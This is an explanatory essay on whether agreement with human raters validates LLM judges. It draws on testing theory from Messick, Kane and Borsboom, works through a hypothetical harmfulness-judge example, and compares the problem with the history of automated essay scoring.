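# Agreement with human raters and the validity of LLM-as-judge evaluations

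## LLM judges, human raters and the meaning of validity

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems. Researchers and companies use LLM judges mostly where no answer key exists. For example, a short program can grade multiple-choice answers but can't check whether a summary of a hospital stay leaves out something the next doctor needs. People can check this, but they are slow and expensive, and one evaluation may involve tens of thousands of responses.

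The usual defence of an LLM judge's scores is human-judge agreement, meaning that the scores closely match the ratings people gave the same responses. How much this agreement shows depends on what the scores mean. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have worked on that problem, which they call validity, since the 1950s.

### What goes in and what comes out

A judge model receives the text of the prompt given to the AI system, the system's response or responses, and usually a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for the verdict. Some also receive a reference answer. Here, "judge" means the model together with its prompt and rubric, since a new rubric can change the verdicts as much as a new model can. The judge outputs a score, a label or a preference between responses. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) adds two optional outputs,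 an explanation of the verdict and suggestions for improving the response.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a typical prompt for scoring. It asks the judge to rate a response from 1 to 10, considering factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. For example, given a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii and a chatbot's response, the judge might return a short explanation and a score of 7.

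Labels sort responses into categories. Safety evaluations often need only two, such as harmful and not harmful. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 medical studies, describes a judge that used four labels. The judge checked whether a system had linked medical terms to the right concepts, and marked each link as correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated.

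To produce a preference, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, two answers about business etiquette in Japan, in both orders. Each time, GPT-4 preferred the answer that came first and described it as more detailed. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice.

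A reference answer helps when the judge might not work out the right answer unaided. In one of the same paper's examples, a shopper buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, and two chatbots put the total at $115 and $295. GPT-4 judged $295 correct and, in its explanation, wrongly added 100, 90 and 90 to get that total. When given only the question, it correctly answered $280. Across ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had written without seeing the chatbots' answers.

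### The standard validation routine

Before relying on an LLM judge, careful evaluators compare its labels with human ratings. They collect human ratings for a sample of responses (the validation set), reduce the ratings to one label per response, and compute how often the judge gives the same label. If the agreement rate looks high enough, they use the judge to score everything else.

*SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether language models keep to the norms of research integrity when a user's framing pushes against them. It needed verdicts on 21,600 responses. Three annotators independently labelled 1,000 of these, 200 from each of five ways of framing the request, using the same rubric as the LLM judges. The annotators' majority label was the standard. GPT-5.5 matched it on 90.8% of the cases with a usable verdict, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement,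 was 0.857 and 0.868 respectively. Most people in the field would call these results strong. Agreement was lowest on the covert framings, both between judges and humans and among the humans.

*SciIntBench* also compared the two judges with each other, and they agreed on 96.3% of the responses for which both gave a valid verdict. This is higher than either judge's agreement with the humans, so the judges must depart from the human label mostly on the same responses. If the audited sample resembles the rest, both judges contradict the human majority on at least 7 of every 100 responses. The agreement figures don't show whether the two models share a blind spot or the annotators missed something that both models caught.

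How researchers combine several human ratings into one label can matter as much as which judge they choose. In one medical study that Li and colleagues describe, the same verdicts from one judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

The routine took its familiar form in 2023 with the MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from creative writing to mathematics. Six chatbots answered all of them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. The authors defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters, one of each kind (or two different humans), give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The results for GPT-4 in pairwise comparison are now history, since the models involved are several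 generations old, but people still reach for them when they defend a judge:

| Verdicts counted | Expected by chance | GPT-4 with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, ties included | 33% | 66% | 63% |
| First turn, ties left out | 50% | 85% | 81% |
| Second turn, ties included | 33% | 66% | 67% |
| Second turn, ties left out | 50% | 85% | 82% |

The idea that a strong model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other comes from "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena", which found 85% agreement between GPT-4 and humans and 81% among humans. The comparison is fair, but it excludes ties, which removed more than a third of the first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and the humans, including those where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was switched. Agreement also depended heavily on which chatbots were competing.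 It ranged from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones, and the six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to a small model with no chat training. The paper acknowledges that it largely neglects safety and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single preference. It expects similar methods to work for honesty and harmlessness with a modified prompt, but does not test this.

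LLM judges have since become common. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, 46% of the papers used an LLM judge and 43% used human evaluation, the first year in which judges were more common. Checking a judge against human raters is the accepted way to validate it, but most papers that use a judge skip this step. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly included such a check, about a third of those that used a judge. Over all six years, 254 of the 679 papers with a judge included one (37.4%). These counts are somewhat noisy because an LLM read the papers; it agreed with human annotators on 88.9% of a sample when deciding whether a paper contained such a check.

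Medical researchers adopted LLM judges later, but quickly. Li and colleagues found 7 studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Among the studies with comparable figures, the median agreement with experts was 83%, the median kappa 0.78 and the median correlation 0.69. Each median comes from only 10 to 13 studies, and the tasks vary widely.

### Constructs, reliability and validity

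In testing theory, a construct is the quality that a score should reflect, such as anxiety or reading comprehension in people, or harmfulness or medical competence in AI systems. Nobody can observe a construct directly. Chehbouni and colleagues use a scheme from political science to describe how researchers get from a construct to a score. Researchers start with a concept that means different things to different people, settle on one definition, turn it into a scoring procedure, and apply the procedure to get scores. With an LLM judge, the rubric and the model together make up the scoring procedure. Errors can occur at each stage, and a comparison with human labels examines the last one most directly. The annotators and the judge may agree very well even if the rubric they share is poor.

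Reliability is the consistency of scores across repetitions, raters, prompts or items. A judge should prefer the same answer whichever order the two appear in, so swapping them is a simple test of reliability. Zheng and colleagues deliberately made this test hard by using pairs of very similar answers from a single model. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time and Claude-v1 24% of the time. Adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but the authors cautioned that this might not make it more accurate.

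The caution is sound, because a measure can be perfectly reliable and still worthless for its purpose. Suppose a program grades medical advice by counting the words. Its scores would be more consistent than any human rater's, but they wouldn't measure medical competence, because a long answer that recommends a fatal dose would score higher than a short one that recommends the right dose. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish random error, which makes a measure unreliable, from systematic error, which makes it invalid. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the random error.

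Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation or use of scores. It therefore applies to a particular interpretation or use of the word-counting program's output, not to the program itself. The output is a good measure of length but a bad measure of medical competence.

### From several validities to one judgement

This usage took decades to settle. Before the Second World War, validating a test generally meant correlating it with a criterion, an outside standard such as later job performance or a teacher's opinion. But many psychological qualities have no satisfactory criterion. A committee of the American Psychological Association (APA) ran into this problem between 1950 and 1954, while deciding what a publisher should investigate before selling a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) recounts that the committee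 had to distinguish four types of validity, each with its own kind of research. Later writers merged two of them, leaving three. Content validity concerned whether the questions covered the subject. Criterion validity concerned whether scores tracked the outside standard, now or in the future. Construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl call the committee's chief innovation, concerned whether scores behaved as a theory of the underlying quality would predict.

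Dividing validity into three kinds let a test's promoters pick just one. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker, argued against this in 1989 and again in 1995. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he treats validity as a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores and the actions people take because of them. That judgement takes into account evidence about content and criteria, as well as the social consequences of using the test. He rejects the older habit of relying on correlation, writing that validity's role "can by no means be fulfilled by a simple correlation coefficient" between scores and a supposed criterion.

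The professional bodies broadly adopted this view. The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the APA and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) jointly publish *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The latest edition, from 2014, defines validity in terms of the support for interpretations of scores. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the people charged with preparing the next edition. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, quotes the 2014 definition and observes that no definition satisfies everyone in the debate.

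The standard way to validate an LLM judge is criterion validation, with human ratings as the criterion. Chehbouni and colleagues use a related term, convergent validity, which means that a new measure correlates with an established measure of the same construct. Using either term assumes that someone has already shown that the human ratings are a good measure.

Messick names two major threats to validity, and both apply almost directly to LLM judges. Construct underrepresentation means that a measure is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. For example, a judge of medical advice would have this problem if it responded to false statements but never to missing warnings. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something outside the construct. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padding each with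 a reworded copy of its own items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version as better about 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of broader mathematical ability. Similarly, plain wording might be irrelevant in a test of what a model knows about drug interactions but central in a test of how well it advises patients.

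Neither threat necessarily lowers agreement between the judge and human raters. If the annotators also overlook missing warnings or favour padded answers, a judge with the same fault can match their labels more closely. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a guide to good practice with LLM judges, accordingly describes correlation with a reference metric as capturing only one aspect of validity.

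The 90.8% agreement in *SciIntBench* directly supports only the claim that, on responses like those in the audit, GPT-5.5 with that rubric usually gives the label that most of three annotators would give. Someone who consults the benchmark probably also wants to know whether the flagged responses really breach research integrity, whether a model that does well on these prompts would also behave well with working scientists, and whether a university should let its staff rely on such a model. Each further conclusion needs assumptions that the comparison with annotators did not test. Michael Kane, a later validity theorist, set out such steps as a chain of inferences.

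## The chain of inference from a judge's verdict to a claim about a model

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, observed that the testing literature covered how to collect each kind of validity evidence but gave little guidance on which kind a particular test needed. Of the 25 validity standards the professional bodies published in 1985, 16 dealt with evidence about criteria and only five with content or constructs. Kane feared that testers would collect whatever evidence was easiest and treat it as a complete answer, making quick progress without knowing whether it was in the right direction.

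Evaluators who use LLM judges face the same temptation, since human-judge agreement takes only a few hundred labels to measure and produces a single number. Kane's remedy is to list what the conclusion depends on and use that list to decide which evidence to collect. He developed the idea further in a 1992 article, a 2006 handbook chapter and a long 2013 article.

### The interpretive argument and the validity argument

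The interpretive argument contains all the inferences and assumptions that lead from a score to a conclusion or a decision. By 2013 Kane called it the interpretation/use argument. The validity argument is the case, strong or weak, for believing that argument. An interpretation of scores is valid to the extent that its interpretive argument is plausible.

Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. Three of the college's assumptions are easy to see: calculus requires algebra, the test measures the algebra that calculus requires, and the cut-off score separates students who are ready from students who aren't. Kane also lists assumptions that the college might overlook. The remedial course has to teach the missing algebra successfully, and students who pass the test must have little to gain from the remedial course.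 The college also assumes that a test and an extra course are a better use of its money than a redesigned calculus course that suits everyone.

The conclusion about calculus depends on the conclusion about algebra, but not the other way around. If the test turned out to measure mostly reading skill, both conclusions would fail. If the calculus teacher covered the necessary algebra in class, the score might stop predicting who passes calculus, but it could still be a good measure of algebra.

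Kane also stresses that interpretations are "made, not found". A school could treat the same reading test as a measure of skill at answering questions about passages, reading comprehension, verbal aptitude or intelligence. The broader interpretations are more interesting but need more support. An LLM judge's flags could likewise be read as marking the answers that this judge rates as bad, the answers that most raters would call harmful, or the answers that would hurt someone.

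An interpretive argument is only as strong as its weakest links, so Kane wants testers to investigate the most doubtful assumptions. The college needs a study to justify its cut-off score, but not to show that calculus uses algebra.

Mislevy (2003), in *Argument Substance and Argument Structure in Educational Assessment*, explains such arguments using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's concepts of warrant and backing. A warrant is the general rule that justifies a step from evidence to a claim, such as "students who score above the cut-off know enough algebra for calculus". Backing is the support for the warrant, such as the calculus grades of past students. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the step fails, such as a student having copied the answers.

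Kane's 1990 report discusses several kinds of inference without settling on a fixed list. Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores"*, names four from Kane's later work: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision rules. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the framework, defines them. Scoring turns an observation into a score. Generalisation treats the score as reflecting performance in the test setting, and extrapolation treats it as reflecting performance in the real world. The last inference applies the score to a decision or action.

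### A judge with 92.5% agreement

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new chatbot gives harmful answers less often than the model it will replace. The developer prompts an LLM judge to label each answer harmful or harmless. To validate the judge, it takes 400 answers from older models and has people label them. By majority vote, they call 200 harmful and 200 harmless. The judge labels the same answers:

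| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: harmful | 190 | 10 |
| Humans: harmless | 20 | 180 |

The judge matches the humans on 370 of the 400 answers, or 92.5%, slightly above either judge's rate in *SciIntBench*. The new model and its predecessor then each answer the same 10,000 test prompts. The judge flags 11.7% of the new model's answers as harmful and 13.4% of its predecessor's. The developer announces that the new model is safer and fit for release, and cites the 92.5% as evidence that the judge can be trusted.

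This conclusion requires all four of Kane's inferences:

| Inference | Step | Warrant | Backing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | From an answer to a label | The judge's labels track harmfulness, with the same error rates for both models | 92.5% agreement on 400 answers from older models |
| Generalisation | From 10,000 prompts to all prompts of that kind | The prompts are a large and fair sample, and neither model trained on them | The number of prompts |
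| Extrapolation | From test prompts to real use | The model that does less harm on the test also does less harm to real users | None |
| Decision | From less harm in use to release | Releasing the model is better than the alternatives | None |

The agreement figure supports the scoring inference. On a set that is half harmful, a judge that tossed a coin would agree with the humans about half the time. The judge's higher agreement shows that it has picked up something that distinguishes the answers people call harmful from the rest, at least among answers by older models.

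But the developer is comparing two models, so its conclusion also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both. If the error rates from the validation set applied to both, the true shares of harmful answers would be about 2% for the new model and 4% for its predecessor. But suppose the new model is no safer than the old one but writes in a calmer style, and the judge wrongly flags 8.2% of its harmless answers rather than 10%. The judge would still flag 11.7% of the new model's answers, so a drop of less than two percentage points in the false alarm rate is enough to produce the whole improvement.

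The validation set can't rule this out because it contains no answers from the new model and is too small to detect such a change. With 20 false alarms among 200 harmless answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 15%. Human labels on a larger sample, drawn from each model's own answers, would address both problems.

Other rebuttals concern the kinds of harm in the set. If the 200 harmful answers mostly give instructions for weapons and drugs, the judge's 5% miss rate applies to answers like these, not to answers that encourage a user's eating disorder. The scoring inference also fails if the human labels are wrong, no matter how closely the judge matches them.

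**Generalisation.** Even if the judge made no mistakes, the result could depend on the particular prompts used. This risk depends partly on sample size. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in flag rates runs from 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points with 10,000 prompts. With 1,000 prompts it would run from −1.2 to 4.6, so the same observed rates could easily have come from two models with equal true flag rates.

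*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions that together suffice for this inference in machine learning benchmarks. The test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. The paper adds that weaker conditions are sometimes enough. The developer's evaluation could fail either of the first two. If the developer used the 10,000 prompts while training the new model, the flag rate may have fallen only on those prompts. If the prompts are really 100 requests, each in 100 slightly different wordings, they carry much less information than 10,000 independent prompts would.

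**Extrapolation.** The developer wants to know about harm to users, who don't write like a safety team. Their conversations may last for hours, switch languages or reach a dangerous topic gradually. Kane notes that there is no sharp line between generalisation and extrapolation, because testers rarely draw a random sample from the situations they care about. The two differ mostly in how far the new situation is from the test. A larger set of short, blunt prompts would improve the generalisation but give the developer little evidence about long conversations.

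Evidence that the ranking of the two models changes in realistic use would defeat this inference. For instance, the new model might refuse blunt requests more often than its predecessor but give in more often after twenty turns of persuasion. The developer could look for this in a limited trial with real users. Agreement between the judge and human raters can't show whether this happens, since the judge saw only the answers in the test.

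**Decision.** A model can be "safer" than its predecessor without being "fit for release", because it may still do too much harm. The developer hasn't named a cut-off, whereas the college in Kane's example had a cut-off score to defend. Kane thought the cut-off was the part most worth checking, since the right one depends on how bad each kind of error is.

Freiesleben and Zezulka take three conditions for decisions from Kane's 2013 article. The decision rule must reflect the good and bad consequences of acting on it, treat relevant groups fairly, and avoid bad systemic effects compared with other rules. The release decision could fail each one. The new model might give fewer harmful answers, but some of them might be far more dangerous. The average might improve while answers to teenagers get worse. And if the company uses the flag rate to decide which models to release, its engineers have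 a reason to train models that avoid flags, much as schools teach to a test.

Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to treating this last step as a matter of validity. He argues that people use "validity" for two incompatible concerns, namely support for what a score means and support for a particular use of it. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that the two differ, since an interpretation can be sound even when a use of the score isn't justified, but they follow Kane in including both in a complete validity analysis. On either view, the developer needs a separate justification for the release, which 92.5% agreement doesn't provide.

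### Narrowing the claim to fit the evidence

Freiesleben and Zezulka write their version of the argument-based approach as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measurement taken on a set of models F, A stands for the additional assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. In the formula, the measurement and the assumptions together imply the inference. For the developer, M(F) consists of the two flag rates, and the developer can't infer anything about harm to users from them without supplying A.

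They recommend a four-step procedure: define the intended inference, specify the conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and limit the inference to what the evidence supports. Researchers then repeat the steps with the narrower inference. The fourth step is the one most often missing from LLM judge validations. Evaluators seldom revise their claim when a judge's agreement is lower than hoped, though they may change the judge.

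Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the procedure to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. Reported error rates on its main challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress on image classification in general. When another team rebuilt the test set using the original method, the models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also stayed largely the same on other image collections. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the evidence supports claims about which models are better more strongly than claims about how often a model will be wrong.

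The developer's claim, "safer than its predecessor", is also about ranking, but it is less secure than the ImageNet rankings for two reasons. First, ImageNet's labels are attached to the photographs, so every model is scored against the same labels, including the wrong ones. An LLM judge labels each model's answers separately, so its errors can favour one model. Second, rankings aren't always stable. The same paper examines the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 models predicted outcomes such as school grades for 15-year-olds. All did poorly, and when researchers resampled the test data, the top model for grades changed more than half the time.

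The paper also treats conceptualisation as a separate inference, whereas Kane groups it with extrapolation. In the paper's scheme, extrapolation leads from one benchmark to other relevant benchmarks, and researchers can check it mainly with data. Conceptualisation leads from benchmarks to the task itself, such as classifying images, and depends mostly on whether the benchmark reflects what the task means. For example, the ImageNet challenge let a model make five guesses per photograph and counted it correct if one guess matched the label. A model that answered "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer got full credit. To see the problem with that rule, someone has to think about what it means to classify an image, because applying the rule to a million more photographs wouldn't reveal it.

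The same applies to the word "harmful" in a judge's rubric. Suppose the rubric covers dangerous instructions but not encouragement of a user's delusions. The new model could then encourage delusions and still do well on every other benchmark with a similar rubric. The developer would find the gap only by comparing the rubric with its own understanding of harm.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's list begins with generalisation and has no separate step for Kane's scoring inference. That makes sense for benchmarks such as ImageNet, where scoring means comparing an output with a stored label. When an LLM judge replaces the stored label, scoring becomes a substantial inference again, and often the most doubtful one.

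If the developer followed the procedure with the evidence it has, it would conclude roughly that the judge flagged fewer answers from the new model than from its predecessor on these test prompts, and that the judge usually agreed with the majority of human raters on answers from older models. This claim is much weaker than "safer and fit for release", but it still gives the developer a reason to investigate further.

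### Validity as a causal relation

Some theorists deny that validity has to do with arguments. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, a mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes mercury expand, regardless of what anyone has argued about thermometers. Borsboom has also complained that Kane's approach covers any interpretation of scores with any kind of support. He thinks validity should concern only claims that a test measures an attribute, such as "this test measures verbal intelligence", and only evidence about whether the attribute causes differences in the scores.

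The objection identifies a real weakness in how LLM judges are usually validated. If nearly all the harmless answers in the developer's validation set were refusals that began with an apology, and the harmful ones rarely apologised, a judge that only looked for an apology could reach 92.5% agreement. It would then pass a new model that apologised and explained how to make the poison anyway. A judge that responds to harm would have the same agreement figure. To tell the two judges apart, the developer would have to change the apology and the harmful content separately and check how each change affects the verdict.

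Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary. In their view, the causal account describes what validity is, while the argument-based account describes how people can come to know whether an inference is valid. This seems right for most practical purposes. The developer can include in its interpretive argument, as part of the warrant for scoring, the causal claim that the judge's labels change because harmfulness changes. Stating the claim makes it obvious that agreement alone is weak backing for it. Even if the judge fully met the causal definition, the developer would still have three inferences to support, because an accurate measurement doesn't settle what decision to make.

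The causal account also has difficulty with attributes that people define by policy. One company may count detailed advice on recreational drug doses as harmful and another as harm reduction, so it's unclear whether there is a single attribute for the scores to respond to. A defender of the causal account could reply that this result is useful, because a developer that can't say which attribute it is measuring shouldn't claim to measure it. An advocate of Kane's approach can reach nearly the same conclusion by restricting the interpretation to "breaks this company's policy" and asking for evidence for that narrower claim.

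The two accounts still disagree about a judge that passes every available check this year but is found next year to have been responding to apologies all along. On Kane's account, the interpretation was well supported and then lost its support, whereas on the causal account the judge was never valid and everyone was mistaken. The causal description fits better with how people ordinarily talk about measurement. But nobody can wait for certainty about causes before reporting a result, and Kane himself accepts that testers never prove an interpretation valid. The disagreement therefore matters less for what the developer should do than for how confidently it should state its conclusions.

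### Arguments that only look complete

Another criticism is that a good writer can make almost any argument look complete. The developer decides which assumptions to list, collects the evidence and writes the conclusion. It could defend at length assumptions that nobody doubted and never mention that the judge might treat the two models differently.

Kane argues that testers must challenge their case as well as build it. In the first three of his six steps, they state the interpretive argument, assess its plausibility and revise it. In the other three, they look for its most doubtful assumptions, test those with new data and evaluate what is left. He compares this with the philosopher Karl Popper's picture of science, in which researchers propose a conjecture and then try to refute it. He also recommends outside critics, who are more likely to notice assumptions that the testers have overlooked.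 Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's image of the inferences as spans of a bridge. One failed span can stop the crossing even if the others are sound, so defending the strong inferences at length does not make up for a weak one.

This answer is only partly satisfying, because a framework can't make a company look for evidence against a model it wants to release, and outside critics usually can't see the validation data. Still, a written argument can help critics see what evidence to request. Readers who see the claim "the judge's error rates are the same for both models" can ask for those rates, whereas they may not realise that the comparison depends on them if they see only "92.5% agreement".

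Every check also relies on further assumptions. To find out whether the judge treats both models alike, the developer needs human labels, and then someone may question the raters, their instructions and how the developer chose the sample. Kane's solution, which scientists normally use, is to treat some assumptions as background knowledge until there is a specific reason to doubt them. A psychologist who records reaction times relies on the physics of electronic timers without testing it. Likewise, the developer can assume that its software stored the answers correctly. It shouldn't simply assume that the judge's error rate is the same for both models, because a new model often writes differently from the old one and a small difference in error rates could reverse the conclusion.

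### The cost of a full argument

The complaint that this takes too long is harder to dismiss. Kane himself wrote in 2006 that validity theory had done better at general frameworks than at "clear guidance on how to validate specific interpretations" (quoted in a presentation from the US National Assessment Governing Board). Chapelle and Voss report in *Validity Argument in Language Testing* that researchers have used the approach for major examinations, including the internet-based Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), but that some have found it challenging. Freiesleben and Zezulka concede that it demands a lot of researchers and is rarely straightforward. The makers of a major language examination can benefit from the work for as long as the examination is in use, which can be years, but an AI developer may replace both the model and the judge within months.

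Because interpretive arguments have separate parts, a developer who changes the evaluation doesn't have to redo the whole argument. A new judge requires new evidence about scoring but doesn't change the quality of the prompt sample. A launch in another country mainly affects extrapolation and the decision. Kane also doesn't require a study of every assumption. Testers can stop once the remaining assumptions aren't especially doubtful, and return to the argument if a new challenge appears.

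The work needed to support these inferences also depends on the claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that more general inferences need stronger conditions and more evidence. An engineer who uses an LLM judge to choose between two drafts of a prompt, and can reverse the choice the next day, needs very little evidence, because they lose only an afternoon if the judge is slightly wrong. A company that tells the public its model is safer and ready for release relies on all four inferences. If it doesn't have time to support them before the launch, it can still publish the flag rates and say which assumptions it hasn't checked.

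## What automated essay scoring showed about agreement with human graders

Testing companies had the same argument over student essays long before anyone used an LLM judge. They had more essays than people could grade cheaply and a program whose scores matched the graders', but critics pointed out that the program couldn't read. By 2006, two developers of a leading program had said in print that matching the graders wasn't enough.

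### From Project Essay Grade to e-rater

Ellis Page created the first essay-scoring program, Project Essay Grade (PEG), in 1966. PEG couldn't measure qualities such as fluency or diction directly, so it used about 30 countable stand-ins, which Page called proxes. Most were surface features such as average sentence length and the number of paragraphs (Ben-Simon and Bennett, 2007, *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*). Page used multiple regression to find the weighted combination of proxes that best predicted the grades people had given. He reported that nobody could tell the program's scores from a human grader's.

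Later developers used the same defence. In a 1995 study that Ben-Simon and Bennett cite, six human ratings of 300 essays from a teacher licensing test correlated with each other at 0.65 on average, while PEG's scores correlated with them at 0.74. GPT-4 also beat human agreement in the MT-Bench study, but PEG had no understanding of the essays. PEG could agree with the graders more than they agreed with each other because each human rating reflects the grader's own quirks as well as the essay. A program fitted to many ratings picks up what the graders have in common and adds no quirks that vary from one grader to the next.

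The Educational Testing Service (ETS), where Messick worked, has used its own program, e-rater, since 1999. That year Burstein and Chodorow, in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, put the average agreement at about 92%, both between human readers and between readers and e-rater. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, explain how the second version computes a score from ten features:

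- Four features are error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics (such as spelling) and style (such as repeated words). Each is roughly the number of errors divided by the number of words.
- "Organization" compares the essay with a five-paragraph model that has an introduction, three supported points and a conclusion. "Development" is the average length of these parts.
- Two features measure how rare the words are and how many letters they have.
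- Two features compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays on the same question that people have already graded.

The program puts the features on a common scale and combines them:

score = a + b(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

Each z is a feature and each w its weight. The constants a and b give the scores the same average and spread as one human grader's. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the essay is true or makes sense. The two topic features made up only 15% of the total weight on average, and they measure which words appear, not what the student says with them. ETS therefore recommends e-rater for tasks that test writing quality, not the correctness of claims.

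### A word count that agrees with graders

Attali and Burstein say a common finding is that a program that considers only an essay's length can agree with human graders almost as well as the graders agree with each other. They say such a system is clearly not valid.

They give no figures, but Ben-Simon and Bennett's data show roughly how large the effect can be. In their study, American eighth-graders each wrote two essays for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national school test. These are the correlations with one human grader's scores:

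| Scorer | Essay 1 | Essay 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Another human grader (about 250 essays) | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| e-rater, mostly statistical weights | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| e-rater, weights chosen by experts | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Number of words | 0.57 | 0.66 |

On these essays, word count agrees with a human grader much less closely than a second human does, so "almost as well" looks too strong. However, Attali and Burstein were referring to agreement rates, which can be a more lenient measure than correlations. Word count still comes within about 0.1 of e-rater, which had a staff of computational linguists working on it.

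Essay length correlates with human scores because students who write fluently and have plenty to say tend to write more in the time allowed. But a student scored on word count could also do well by repeating one sentence, so length is useful evidence of quality only when students aren't trying to write long essays.

Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT, thinks length predicts scores so well mostly because the tests are so short. His paper *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* combines published studies with data from his own students. Length accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores when students have 25 minutes, about 20% when they have an hour, and 10% or less when they have 72 hours. Perelman opposes machine scoring, and the paper's subtitle is "The Case Against Automated Essay Scoring". The figures come from different tests and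 students, so time isn't the only difference between them. Word limits could also explain part of the drop, because length can't predict much when everyone writes about the same amount. Still, the drop is large enough that a program's agreement with human graders on 25-minute essays is weak evidence of how it would do on coursework.

Attali and Burstein tried to make e-rater's features relatively independent of length. Perelman replies that the organization and development features still reflect length, and he is right arithmetically, since the number of parts multiplied by their average length is roughly the length of the essay. The version of e-rater that Ben-Simon and Bennett tested also counted words directly and gave word count 30% of the weight. Its scores correlated with length at 0.81 and 0.84 on the two essays, compared with 0.57 and 0.66 for the human scores. e-rater therefore agreed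 fairly well with the graders while relying on length much more than they did.

### The response within testing

Some testing specialists had already warned against relying on agreement. In *Validity and Automated Scoring: It's Not Only the Scoring*, Bennett and Bejar (1997) trace the habit to early researchers, who converted answers from conventional tests into a form a computer could read and so concentrated on the statistical properties of the scores. Attali and Burstein report that Bennett and Bejar also urged testers not to judge a program by human ratings, because graders make many mistakes and a program tuned to match them may be worse than it could have been.

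In 2002, Kane, with Brian Clauser and David Swanson, applied validity theory to performance tests scored by computer. They argued that these tests must meet the same standards as any other test, but that computer scoring changes which parts of the validity argument need the most attention.

Ben-Simon and Bennett thought people should care how a computer scores essays, even if its scores are comparable to human scores. They tested the effect of letting writing experts choose e-rater's weights. Two committees of five experts worked separately. Before learning how e-rater measured each quality, both committees wanted 63–71% of the score to depend on organization, development and treatment of the topic. The statistically derived weights gave these only 20–21%. The experts gave length 4–11%, compared with 30% in e-rater.

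One committee then saw the statistical weights and moved towards them. The other didn't see them, and its final weights produced the expert version in the table above, which agreed with human graders less than the statistical version did. There's little sign that the expert version was more valid. It predicted results on a separate NAEP writing test, which some of the same students took, slightly less well than the statistical version. When the committee reviewed the essays on which its version and a human grader differed most, its members' own scores were much closer to the human's. Choosing essays with the largest differences was bound to make the program look bad, but the committees' comments suggest a real cause. Both committees wanted organization to count for a lot, but e-rater's organization feature recognised only the five-paragraph essay, a problem that changing its weight couldn't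 fix.

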